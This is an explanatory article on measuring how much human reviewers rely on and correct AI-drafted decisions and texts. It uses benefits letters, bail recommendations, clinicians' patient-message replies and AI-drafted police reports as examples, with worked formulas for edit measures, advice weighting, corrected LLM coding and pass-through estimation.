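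They could not show that the PSA's total error rate for new crimes was higher. The judge alone does better if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. If the two mistakes count equally, the result is inconclusive. For violent crime the threshold is only 0.35, so the judge alone does better even if unnecessary bail counts as a much less serious mistake.

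Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often, but it did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. These interim results come from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

### Replacing the recommendation with a letter

The same method works for any AI whose decisions researchers can compute afterwards, even one that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with Llama 3, a freely available language model. They gave the model the facts behind each person's PSA scores and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by a detailed explanation. Its decisions would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's. The researchers could ignore the explanations because no judge or arrested person read them, but in the benefits office the explanation makes up most of the letter the claimant reads.

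The simplest way to fit a letter into the framework is to code it as a grant or a refusal and ignore everything else. This violates the first assumption, because the AI's wording reaches the claimant whether or not it changes the caseworker's decision. Two letters can both grant a claim while only one explains clearly that the claimant must report a new job.

Suppose the tool never changes a decision, and caseworkers grant the same 700 of every 1,000 claims with or without it. The AI's instructions are clearer than the caseworkers' own, however, so claimants report changes in income sooner and overpayments fall from 40 to 25. Grants without an overpayment rise from 660 to 675. The formula then gives

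(2.5% − 4%) − (67.5% − 66%) = −3 points,

or 30 fewer wrong decisions, when every decision is the same. The 15 avoided overpayments are a real benefit of the tool. The formula counts them twice, once as ineligible claims that caseworkers stopped granting and once as eligible claims that they stopped refusing.

The alternative is to treat the whole text as the decision. This restores the first assumption, since a claimant should react the same way to the same words whoever wrote them. But the AI and the caseworker then agree only when the caseworker sends the draft unchanged.

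Suppose caseworkers send 550 of every 1,000 drafts unchanged, reword 410 and change the decision in 40. The office wants to know how many claimants phone because they don't understand their letter. It gets 30 calls about the unchanged letters and 20 about the others, a rate of 5%. If it had sent every draft unreviewed, it would still have had the 30 calls, plus anywhere from 0 to 450 calls about the drafts caseworkers changed. The rate without review could be anything from 3% to 48%, so review might have raised the rate by as much as two percentage points or lowered it by as much as 43.

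Coding only the decision would leave just the 40 overrides unknown and narrow the range from 45 points to four. But it would also assume that the caseworkers' rewording of 410 letters made no difference to their readers, and better wording may be much of what the office is paying for.

The problem is even worse when the comparison is with letters that caseworkers write from scratch. Hardly any of those will match the AI's draft word for word, so in almost every case the draft's outcome is unknown.

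A compromise is to code several features of each letter, such as the decision, the income figure, the legal rule and the appeal deadline. Ben-Michael and colleagues expect that their framework can extend to decisions with more than two options. But the number of options grows quickly as features are added. Five yes-or-no features make 32 kinds of letter and ten make 1,024, which soon leaves few cases of each kind to compare. The researcher must also assume that uncoded features don't affect the outcome. This may be reasonable for a narrow outcome. The tone of a letter probably has little effect on whether its income figure is correct, but it could easily affect whether a claimant appeals.

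### What the office can observe

| | Bail recommendation | Drafted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The judge decides without the recommendation in half the cases | Nobody writes this letter once every caseworker starts from a draft |
| Person with AI | The judge decides with it in the other half | The office has the letter and can follow what happens to the claimant |
| AI alone: what it would do | Researchers can compute it for every case | The office can store the draft |
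| AI alone: how it would turn out, compared with the person | Unknown where the PSA would release someone and the judge does not | Unknown for every draft that the caseworker changed |

The last row is a new form of the selective labels problem, with the caseworker's editing in place of the judge's decision. The drafts that went out as written are probably better than average, so judging the AI by their known outcomes would probably overstate the quality of its drafts overall.

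In the original example, review lowered the error rate from 8% to 6%. Of the 960 letters that kept the draft's decision, 50 were wrong, or 5.2%. A manager who took 5.2% as the AI's error rate would underestimate it by almost three points. Review would then seem to have made the letters slightly less accurate, because 6% of all the letters sent were wrong.

### Drafts that nobody sees

One partial remedy is to have the AI draft letters that no caseworker or claimant sees. The hidden half of the Dane County trial did this with recommendations. A benefits office could do it for a few months before introducing a drafting tool, or for a random share of claims afterwards. The caseworker and the tool would each write a letter from the same file, and the office would send the caseworker's letter and store the tool's.

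The office then has two of the three texts for each claim, and graders who don't know which is which can check both against the file. In the invented office they would find that 10% of the caseworkers' letters and 8% of the drafts were wrong. If a trial has also shown that the tool lowers the error rate by four points, the equation linking the two effects supplies the rest:

review effect = −4 − (8 − 10) = −2 points.

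The office would have estimated the effect of review without sending any unreviewed drafts. This works only for errors that graders can find by reading. Graders can't tell how many claimants would have misunderstood the AI's letter or missed a deadline because of it.

The method also requires staff who still write their own letters, and AI drafts like the ones those staff would have received in practice. Such drafts are hard to produce if the tool depends on notes or choices from the person using it.

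### Old cases

A researcher can run the tool on cases that people handled before it arrived, so that nobody has to be asked to work without it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this at a rural hospital system. They assembled about 146,000 pairs of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, from messages sent through an online portal between January 2020 and September 2024.

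The number can mislead, because the researchers set aside about 144,000 of the pairs for training. They tested the AI drafts on three much smaller sets:

- 300 real messages with the replies that 196 clinicians had sent at the time
- 300 real messages with new replies from four paid clinicians who did not face the usual time pressure
- 100 partly artificial messages, which the researchers could publish and give to commercial models, also with replies from paid clinicians

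Seegmiller and colleagues compared drafts with replies by training a language model to find content in the draft that matched each sentence of the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to add whatever appeared only in the reply and delete whatever appeared only in the draft. Their score combines the share of the reply that the draft covered with the share of the draft that matched the reply, and 100% would mean that the clinician had nothing to change.

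The best commercial model the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% on the 100 published messages. It covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its text matched theirs. The researchers then had three clinicians answer 40 of the same messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. These clinician-written drafts scored 24% on average.

A low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad, because two competent clinicians rarely write the same reply. That is also why so few cases are alike when the whole text is treated as the decision. Newer models may score higher, but a colleague's reply would still score low on this measure.

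The study gives better evidence about differences that recur across many replies. On average, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while the smaller models did so in 2% unless the researchers adapted them. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

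Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the 26% as the reduction in editing that a clinician could expect, but no clinician edited any of these drafts. The article from Dartmouth says the portal uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital had not adopted such a tool. The calculation assumes that clinicians would not defer to the draft at all and would edit it into the reply they would have written without it. Real clinicians might accept a different but adequate answer, or miss a mistake, and either way would edit less than the score predicts.

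Asking clinicians to rate the drafts avoids treating one old reply as the correct answer. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated AI replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two models the hospital managed itself to drafts from Epic, a supplier of medical records software. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The clinicians also expected the drafts from the hospital's models to need less editing, but this was again a prediction, and no patient received the new drafts.

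Old cases therefore supply the person's unaided text and the AI's text, but not what the person would have sent after seeing the draft. At a hospital that already uses drafts, the missing text is instead what the clinician would have written alone. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used records from Stanford Health Care, which stored the patient's message, the AI's first draft and the clinician's final reply. The records from October 2024 to January 2025 contain 146,681 complete sets, which let researchers compare each draft with its final version.

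### Which drafts survive

Stanford's records allow this comparison only because the hospital kept the drafts, and many police departments did not keep theirs. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, writes a police report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer then edits and signs it.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated what records Axon's Draft One left. Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. If an officer copied the text into another company's records system and closed the browser tab, the draft was lost. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

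Besides lacking the AI-alone comparison, researchers may be unable to tell which reports belong in the group with AI. Axon's logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but a department could not easily use them to list its AI-written reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 AI-written reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in the text and could search for "draft one".

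An auditor who has only the signed version of a police report drafted by AI can't tell whether the AI invented an error and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such reports, recounts an AI error from medicine. An AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

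Researchers can measure some effects of AI assistance without seeing the AI's draft. For example, the committee cites a randomized trial that found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports with and without AI. But to find out whether officers correct the AI's mistakes, researchers need to know what the AI wrote.

California now requires police to keep that text. According to Police1, the governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, if an officer uses AI to create any part of an official report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also record who used the AI and which audio or video it drew on, and every AI-assisted report must carry a disclosure.

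Utah passed a weaker law. According to EFF, officers there must disclose that a report contains AI-generated text and certify that they checked it, but only California also requires the draft to be kept. A researcher should be able to find the reports written with AI in either state, but compare them with what the AI wrote only in California.

When California's bill became law, EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed Draft One, departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product. Axon seems to have changed it, since its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing functions. The drafts can help researchers only if departments use such a function. In July, Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) objected that nothing suggested the product made reports any better.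 Stored drafts would at least let researchers check what officers' review contributes.

Stored first drafts would not give researchers everything they need, because an officer contributes to a Draft One report before the AI writes it. According to Axon's guide, the officer chooses the recordings, the type of incident and the length, and can type or dictate further details. The system records only that the officer added details, not the details themselves. A stored first draft is therefore not entirely the AI's work, and a researcher could not later recreate the same inputs to generate a second draft.

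The drafts that officers throw away may also be missing. Axon advises officers to discard a draft if they think revising it would take longer than writing the report themselves. If an officer then writes the report by hand, the department could argue that it need not keep the draft because AI created no part of the official report. The archive would then lack the drafts that officers considered worst, and estimates of the AI's error rate based on it would be too low.

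## Measuring how far a reviewer followed a draft

In the Dane County trial, overrides were easy to count because the judge's decision either matched the recommendation or didn't. An office that stores both the AI's draft letters and the final versions can compare them too, but many pairs will differ somewhere, and the change may be a moved comma, a corrected income figure or a reversed decision. Counting every changed letter as an override would make reviewers look very active, while counting only reversed decisions would miss changes such as a corrected appeal deadline. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter before they can report how often reviewers overrode the AI.

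### Measures of editing

The simplest measures count changes in the text. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, counted it in characters and divided by the length of the longer text, so that long and short documents were comparable:

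normalised edit distance = edits ÷ length of the longer text.

The result is 0 if the texts are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The formula works equally well with words as the unit.

The *share retained* approaches the same question from the other side. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the version that one software supplier uses:

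share retained = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or substituted ÷ words in the final version).

This number can fall below zero. If a caseworker cuts a 200-word draft to 50 words, the 150 deletions give 1 − 150/50, or −200%, even though the AI wrote every word the claimant reads. It is clearer to count the matching words and report them as a share of both the draft (25% here) and the final version (100%).

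Counting *factual claims changed* requires someone to list the statements in each text that the file or the rules could prove wrong, such as an income or a deadline:

claims changed = claims altered + claims removed + claims added.

The coders need a rule for dividing sentences into claims, since "you earned $1,450 in March" could be one claim or two.

The *change in the operative decision* is 1 if the final version grants what the draft refused or refuses what the draft granted, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all letters is the override rate, which is 4% in the invented office.

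All four measures compare two texts. They describe what the reviewer changed, not what the reviewer would have written without the draft. Psychologists get closer to that with the *weight of advice*, which they use in experiments where a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's and then gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment).

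Suppose a caseworker calculates a claimant's monthly income as $1,200 before opening the draft. The draft has $1,600, and the caseworker settles on $1,500. The weight of advice is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, because the caseworker moved three quarters of the way towards the draft. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The average in advice-taking experiments is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The weight is undefined if the initial judgment equals the advice, and it exceeds 1 if the person moves past the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports values above 1 in about 6% of cases and follows the usual practice of resetting them to 1.

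An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people copied it and half ignored it. The result also depends on how the average is calculated. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised their forecasts after seeing an AI's recommendation. The average weight was 0.38 when each participant counted equally, but 0.65 when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds. The second method gives more influence to rounds in which the first forecast was far from the recommendation.

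The main obstacle for an office is that nobody records an initial judgment. To get one, the office would have to make caseworkers read the file and decide before they see the draft, which would use up much of the time the tool is meant to save. It could do this for a small random sample of claims. But caseworkers who have already decided may treat a draft differently from those who see the draft first, so the sample may not represent ordinary review.

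### Two short letters

Suppose the AI drafts this letter:

> We have checked your claim. You are now entitled to housing support from 1 March. If you disagree with this decision, appeal by 30 April.

The caseworker finds that the claimant is ineligible and changes "now" to "not". In another case, the AI drafts this:

> Your application was successful. You will receive $310 monthly commencing 1 March. Please notify us promptly if your circumstances change.

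The caseworker prefers plainer English and sends this:

> Your claim is approved. We will pay $310 monthly from 1 March. Please tell us quickly if your situation changes.

| | Entitlement letter | Payment letter |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 of 25 | 10 of 20 |
| Normalised edit distance, in words | 4% | 50% |
| Share retained | 96% | 50% |
| Factual claims changed | 1 | 0 |
| Operative decision changed | Yes | No |

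The entitlement letter's edit distance, measured in characters, is under 1%. An office that treated heavily edited letters as overrides would flag the payment letter and miss the reversal in the entitlement letter.

Some researchers try to measure changes in meaning by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and calculating how far the numbers move. Small and colleagues did this with summaries of hospital stays. Doctors changed 31.5% of the AI's text by edit distance, but the measured shift in meaning was only 2.4%. Important edits can still produce a small shift, because texts on related subjects score as similar. As the researchers explain, notes about pneumonia and influenza are more alike on this measure than notes about pneumonia and a knee replacement. A letter granting housing support and a letter refusing it would probably also score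 as very similar, since they are about the same subject.

The changes may not be the reviewer's own if the reviewer asks another AI tool to tidy the text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave students' essays to language models and found that the meaning shifted significantly even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, but the corrected version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An office that compared only the first draft with the final version would attribute such a change to the reviewer.

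### What hospitals found

Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals, because their electronic records log what clinicians open and click. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used these logs to measure how often 75 healthcare professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the AI.

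NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* defines a draft as "used" if the clinician clicked "Start with Draft" when the system showed one. This definition includes clinicians who clicked the button and then deleted everything, but excludes those who read the draft and typed the same advice into a blank reply.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counted the same click at Stanford and also found an average of 20%. Averages ranged from 11% for primary care nurses to 44% for clinical pharmacists, though the study included only four of those nurses and eight pharmacists. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 12% for more than 21,000 drafts at another health system.

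Other hospitals measured what happened to the text after the click. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, studied 7,605 drafts at the University of Wisconsin's health system, of which physicians used 1,327. They left 202 identical or nearly identical, which is 2.6% of all the drafts but 15% of the ones they used. Another 502 stayed broadly similar. The remaining 623 used drafts, almost half, must have been categorized as "different", a category that also included drafts nobody touched, so it doesn't distinguish rewritten drafts from ignored ones.

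*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, a much higher share than in the American studies. Only 227 of those 529 replies kept 10% or more of the suggested text, but that count depends on the measure. The researchers used two standard scores for word overlap, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, and set the 10% threshold with BLEU-1. The 302 replies below the threshold had a median score of 1% on BLEU-1 and 58% on ROUGE-1. The drafts and replies were too similar in length to explain this gap, so some of those clinicians may have kept much more of the draft than their BLEU-1 scores indicate.

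Even replies started from a blank page had a median ROUGE-1 overlap of 16% with the draft, because two answers to the same question share some words. A small overlap therefore doesn't prove that anyone used the draft. The study's figure for "words adjusted" is a weaker measure because it is only the difference in word count, so it would be 0% if a clinician replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others.

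Clinicians seem to edit less when the AI listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. At the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

People have to read a reviewer's edits to find out what they concern. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight coders label 713 edits from 200 notes. Software marked every changed word, and the coders then judged each change together with its surrounding sentences. About 40% of the edits concerned tests, procedures and orders for them, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, with some edits in more than one group. Only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty.

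These figures aren't an error rate, because a doctor who adds a missing detail and a doctor who corrects a dangerous dose both count as editing medication. The researchers also sampled only notes that somebody had edited, so the study can't show how many mistakes clinicians left uncorrected. Many edits have little to do with mistakes. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described shortening wordy drafts and making them sound professional, and one said a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". Counting retained words can also understate how much a reviewer changed. In examples from the San Diego rollout, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance.

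### Why edited letters can look worse

Comparing how edited and unedited letters turn out can mislead an office that measures editing, because the edited letters may have started as worse drafts. Suppose that, of 100 drafts, caseworkers judged 80 to be good and sent them unchanged, and they heavily edited the other 20.

| | Letters | Wrong if sent unedited | Wrong as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, not edited | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 2 (2.5%) |
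| Poor drafts, heavily edited | 20 | 12 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| All letters | 100 | 14 (14%) | 5 (5%) |

The office can see only the last column. In a regression of errors on editing, edited letters are 12.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong, and a manager might tell staff to stop interfering with the drafts. In fact the caseworkers removed nine of the 12 errors in the letters they edited. The comparison adds two different things together:

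edited minus unedited = effect of editing on the edited letters + difference in draft quality

12.5 = (15 − 60) + (60 − 2.5) = −45 + 57.5.

The difference in draft quality is a confounder because it affects both whether a caseworker edits the letter and whether the letter is wrong. Adjusting for it works only if the researcher can measure whatever prompted the edit. A caseworker may have noticed that the AI misread a payslip, and the length of the letter or the type of claim won't capture that. Having graders check both the draft and the final version blind is safer, and would fill in the middle column for any errors they can find.

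The same problem affects estimates of time saved. NYU Tandon reports a median response time of 331 seconds for clinicians who started with the draft and 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. But the clinicians chose which drafts to use, and they may have used them more often for messages that were quicker to answer anyway.

Small and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving doctors no choice about what to edit. Ten doctors in training received two summaries of each hospital stay, one by an AI and one by the patient's own physicians, without knowing which was which, and had three minutes to improve each. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians', which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the AI's summaries were better. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They found less invented or erroneous content in the physicians' version in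 52 of 200 comparisons, less in the AI's in 19, and no difference in the rest. The AI's summaries received less editing but were more often the worse of the two on this measure, though most of the differences were slight and the AI models date from 2023.

Taylor and colleagues propose monitoring editing over time, both to roughly gauge the quality of the drafts and to notice when physicians become less vigilant. But Kasneci and Kasneci warned that a rise in unedited notes could mean either better drafts or less careful reading.

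### What an unedited draft can mean

A reviewer may send a draft unedited out of agreement, deference or inattention, and the stored text is the same in each case. Suppose three caseworkers each send an AI-drafted refusal without editing it. One recalculated the claimant's income and got the same answer as the AI. Another got a different answer but assumed the AI was right. The third was in a hurry and didn't read the file.

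*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that count how often people accept an AI's output. An alternative is the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. It does for a yes-or-no decision roughly what the weight of advice does for a number. Suppose caseworkers record decisions on 100 claims before seeing the AI's drafts, and 88 of their decisions match the drafts. In the other 12 cases, they switch to the AI's decision nine times. The final letters follow the draft in 97% of cases, but this overstates deference because the caseworkers had already reached the same decision in most of them. The switch fraction is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

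Audit logs can help identify inattention. A caseworker who opened a long file for four seconds did not check it. But researchers can't tell from a log whether a caseworker who did check the file agreed with the draft or gave in to it. If there is no initial judgment, they need other evidence, such as planted errors or pass-through. Planted errors are known mistakes that researchers put into drafts. Pass-through is how much the chance of a given decision rises when the draft happens to recommend it.

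### Using a language model to code the edits

Eight people can label 713 edits, but an office that sends 10,000 letters a year will want a language model to do most of the reading. Seegmiller and colleagues trained a model to match replies with drafts, and it agreed with human experts 96% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough to use without further checks depends on which cases the model gets wrong.

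Suppose new and experienced caseworkers both make substantive changes to 20% of their letters, but experienced caseworkers also reword more sentences for style. The model catches every substantive change. Among the remaining letters, it wrongly flags rewording as substantive in 5% of those by new caseworkers and 20% of those by experienced ones. The measured rate of substantive changes is then 24% for new caseworkers and 36% for experienced ones, a 12-point difference that doesn't exist. If the two groups send equal numbers of letters, the model still classifies 90% of them correctly.

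Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels with the same 90% accuracy. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to repeat 37 social science labelling tasks on real texts, then checked 2,361 hypotheses against results from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that didn't exist. The risk varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but model accuracy explained little of the variation in risk. None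 of the tasks involved coding edits.

Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions. An office should therefore settle on its model and instructions before it looks at any results.

### Correcting the codes with a hand-coded sample

A researcher can correct for these mistakes by having people code a random sample of the same letters. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that makes no assumptions about how the AI produces its codes. For an average, the formula as *PERRY* (2025) gives it amounts to

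estimate = average model code for all letters + average of (hand code − model code) in the sample.

Suppose the model flags a substantive change in 31% of 10,000 letters. People then code a random 500. In that sample the model flags 150 letters, but the coders find a real change in only 105 of those, plus 15 that the model missed. The model's rate in the sample is 30% and the true rate is 24%, so

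estimate = 31% + (24% − 30%) = 25%.

Without the correction, the office would report a narrow but wrong 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 32%. The corrected interval runs from about 22% to 28%. Hand coding alone would give about 20% to 28%, so the model's codes make the estimate only slightly more precise. If the codes were poor enough, they could make it less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the model's codes receive.

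To compare groups of caseworkers, a researcher needs a corrected code for each letter. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning. Let g be the code that a statistical model predicts from the AI's code and other facts about the letter, h the hand code, p the chance that the letter enters the hand-coded sample, and S equal to 1 if it does and 0 if not. Then

corrected code = g + (S ÷ p) × (h − g).

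For most letters S is 0, and the corrected code is the prediction. With 500 letters sampled out of 10,000, p is 0.05. If the prediction for a sampled letter is 0.7 and the coder finds no change, its corrected code is 0.7 + 20 × (0 − 0.7), or −13.3. If the coder finds a change, it is 6.7. Neither value makes sense for a single letter, but each sampled letter also stands in for 19 that nobody checked, and the errors cancel out on average. The researcher then uses the corrected codes as the outcome in an ordinary regression, for example to see whether experienced caseworkers change more claims. The researcher must fit the model that predicts a letter's code using only other letters, so that the letter's own code doesn't influence its prediction.

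Every letter must have a known chance of being sampled, and that chance must be above zero. The office can check flagged letters more often than the rest, but it can't check only those, because it would never discover what the model missed. It also can't use whichever letters supervisors happened to read.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that hand-coding 5 to 10% of the texts is typically enough. That is 500 to 1,000 of the 10,000 letters, but only 30 to 60 for an office with 600, which is too few to estimate an error rate with much confidence. Small samples also make real effects hard to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections like these brought false positives down to the expected rate, but increased the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. In their tests, the false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels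 alone, compared with 30 to 40% when human and AI labels were mixed without a correction. For a small study, it may be better to code the letters only by hand.

All of this assumes that the hand codes are right, which is doubtful for edits. Even after training, Guo and colleagues' coders reached an agreement score of only 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to such cases. Two people code each letter in the sample, and an expert settles a random subset. That subset can include more of the letters on which the coders disagree, but it must also include some on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. The researcher uses the expert's rulings to correct the hand codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the model. In tests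 with simulated and partly real data, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's rulings alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative. The method still treats the expert's rulings as correct, so the office needs a written rule for what makes a change substantive before coding starts.

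## Using chance differences between drafts

A cutoff in a risk score lets researchers compare nearly identical cases that got different recommendations. A drafting tool usually has no score, but if the office ran the same claim through it twice, it might get two different letters. A language model writes text piece by piece and picks each piece at random, with likelier pieces picked more often. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the likeliest. For some claims, one run produces a refusal and the next a grant. The caseworker sees only one draft, and chance decides which. The hotline glitch in Allegheny County also gave similar cases different scores, but not at random.

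### The method of Athey, Imbens and Ji

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this randomness to estimate effects. Its examples are content that companies show to users, such as chatbot replies and rental listings. In the main example, a language model writes pitches asking people to approve loans on a lending platform, and a researcher wants to know whether concrete pitches win more approvals than vague ones. Comparing approval rates between the people who saw each kind isn't enough, because the model tailors its pitches to each person. It may write concrete pitches for people who like them, and those people may approve more loans whichever kind they see.

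The solution is to record, for each person, one pitch that the system could have shown but didn't. Let V be 1 if the pitch the person saw is concrete and 0 if it is vague, let N be the same for the pitch the person didn't see, and let Y be 1 if the person approves the loan. If each pitch had the same chance of being the one on the screen, then

effect = (average Y where V = 1 and N = 0) − (average Y where V = 0 and N = 1).

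Everyone in this comparison had one concrete and one vague pitch available, and only chance determined which one they saw. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know anything about the people or why the model wrote those pitches for them. The comparison excludes people whose two pitches were both concrete or both vague. They could only have seen one kind, and comparing the all-concrete people with the all-vague people would bring back the original problem.

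When the system was more likely to show one item than the other, the researcher also needs their relative probability. If the unseen pitch was a quarter as likely as the one shown, the pitch shown had a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The researcher divides each outcome by the probability of the item the person saw, which gives more weight to outcomes that followed less likely items.

Some model suppliers report the probability of each piece of text, but the probability of one exact letter is minuscule. The researcher usually needs the chance of getting any concrete pitch, and the easiest way to estimate it is to run the model again several times with the same input and count. A single extra run is enough to make a fair pair, because either text could equally well have come first. (The paper's introduction suggests weighting two such texts by their probabilities. With independent runs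 this would be a mistake, and the paper's later theory treats the pair as even.)

The features of a text often occur together, which affects how the estimate should be interpreted. Concrete pitches may also contain more stories or make the reader feel guiltier. Athey and colleagues estimate the effect of a concrete pitch as the system writes it, including everything that tends to accompany concreteness. They call this a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect because it averages over the pairs of texts as well as the people. A company needs this estimate when deciding whether to steer its system towards concrete pitches. To isolate the effect of concreteness alone, a researcher needs pairs that differ in concreteness but match on the other features, and some systems never produce such pairs.

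### Pass-through in the benefits office

Athey and colleagues don't discuss people who correct an AI's work, so applying their method to reviewers is an extension. In the benefits office, the draft takes the place of the pitch, and the caseworker's final decision takes the place of the loan approval. The method then gives the pass-through, which the office would estimate in five steps.

1. **Redraw.** Run the tool nine more times on each claim, with the same input and settings, and show nobody the results.
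2. **Code.** Label each of the ten drafts as a grant or a refusal.
3. **Select.** Keep the claims on which the ten drafts disagree.
4. **Count.** Work out the chance of the decision in the draft that the caseworker saw. If five of the ten drafts refuse, the chance of seeing a refusal was 5 in 10, because any of the ten could have come first.
5. **Compare.** Divide by these chances and compare the final decisions after refusing drafts with those after granting drafts.

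Suppose the office finds 200 claims on which five drafts refuse and five grant. Caseworkers happened to see a refusing draft for 100 of them and a granting draft for the other 100. They refused 90% of the claims after a refusing draft and 20% after a granting one, so

pass-through = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

If no caseworker ever does the opposite of what a draft recommends just because the draft recommends it, then in 70% of these claims the decision depends on which draft the caseworker gets, in 20% the caseworker would refuse either way, and in 10% they would grant either way. The final decision matches the draft in 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%, so counting matches would overstate deference.

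Suppose there are another 200 claims on which eight of the ten drafts refuse.

| | Five of ten drafts refuse | Eight of ten drafts refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 200 |
| Caseworker saw a refusing draft | 100 | 160 |
| Refused after a refusing draft | 90 (90%) | 152 (95%) |
| Caseworker saw a granting draft | 100 | 40 |
| Refused after a granting draft | 20 (20%) | 18 (45%) |
| Pass-through | 0.70 | 0.50 |

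Adding the two columns together overstates the pass-through, because most of the claims with refusing drafts come from the second column, where caseworkers refuse more often regardless of the draft. In the combined data, caseworkers refused 242 of the 260 claims with a refusing draft (93%) and 38 of the 140 with a granting draft (27%), a difference of 0.66. Even if caseworkers ignored the drafts and refused 50% of the claims in the first column and 80% in the second, the same calculation would show a pass-through of about 0.10.

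Weighting removes this error. In the first column every claim has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. In the second, claims with a refusing draft have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and claims with a granting draft have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Then

refusals after a refusing draft: (90 × 2 + 152 × 1.25) ÷ 400 = 92.5%

refusals after a granting draft: (20 × 2 + 18 × 5) ÷ 400 = 32.5%

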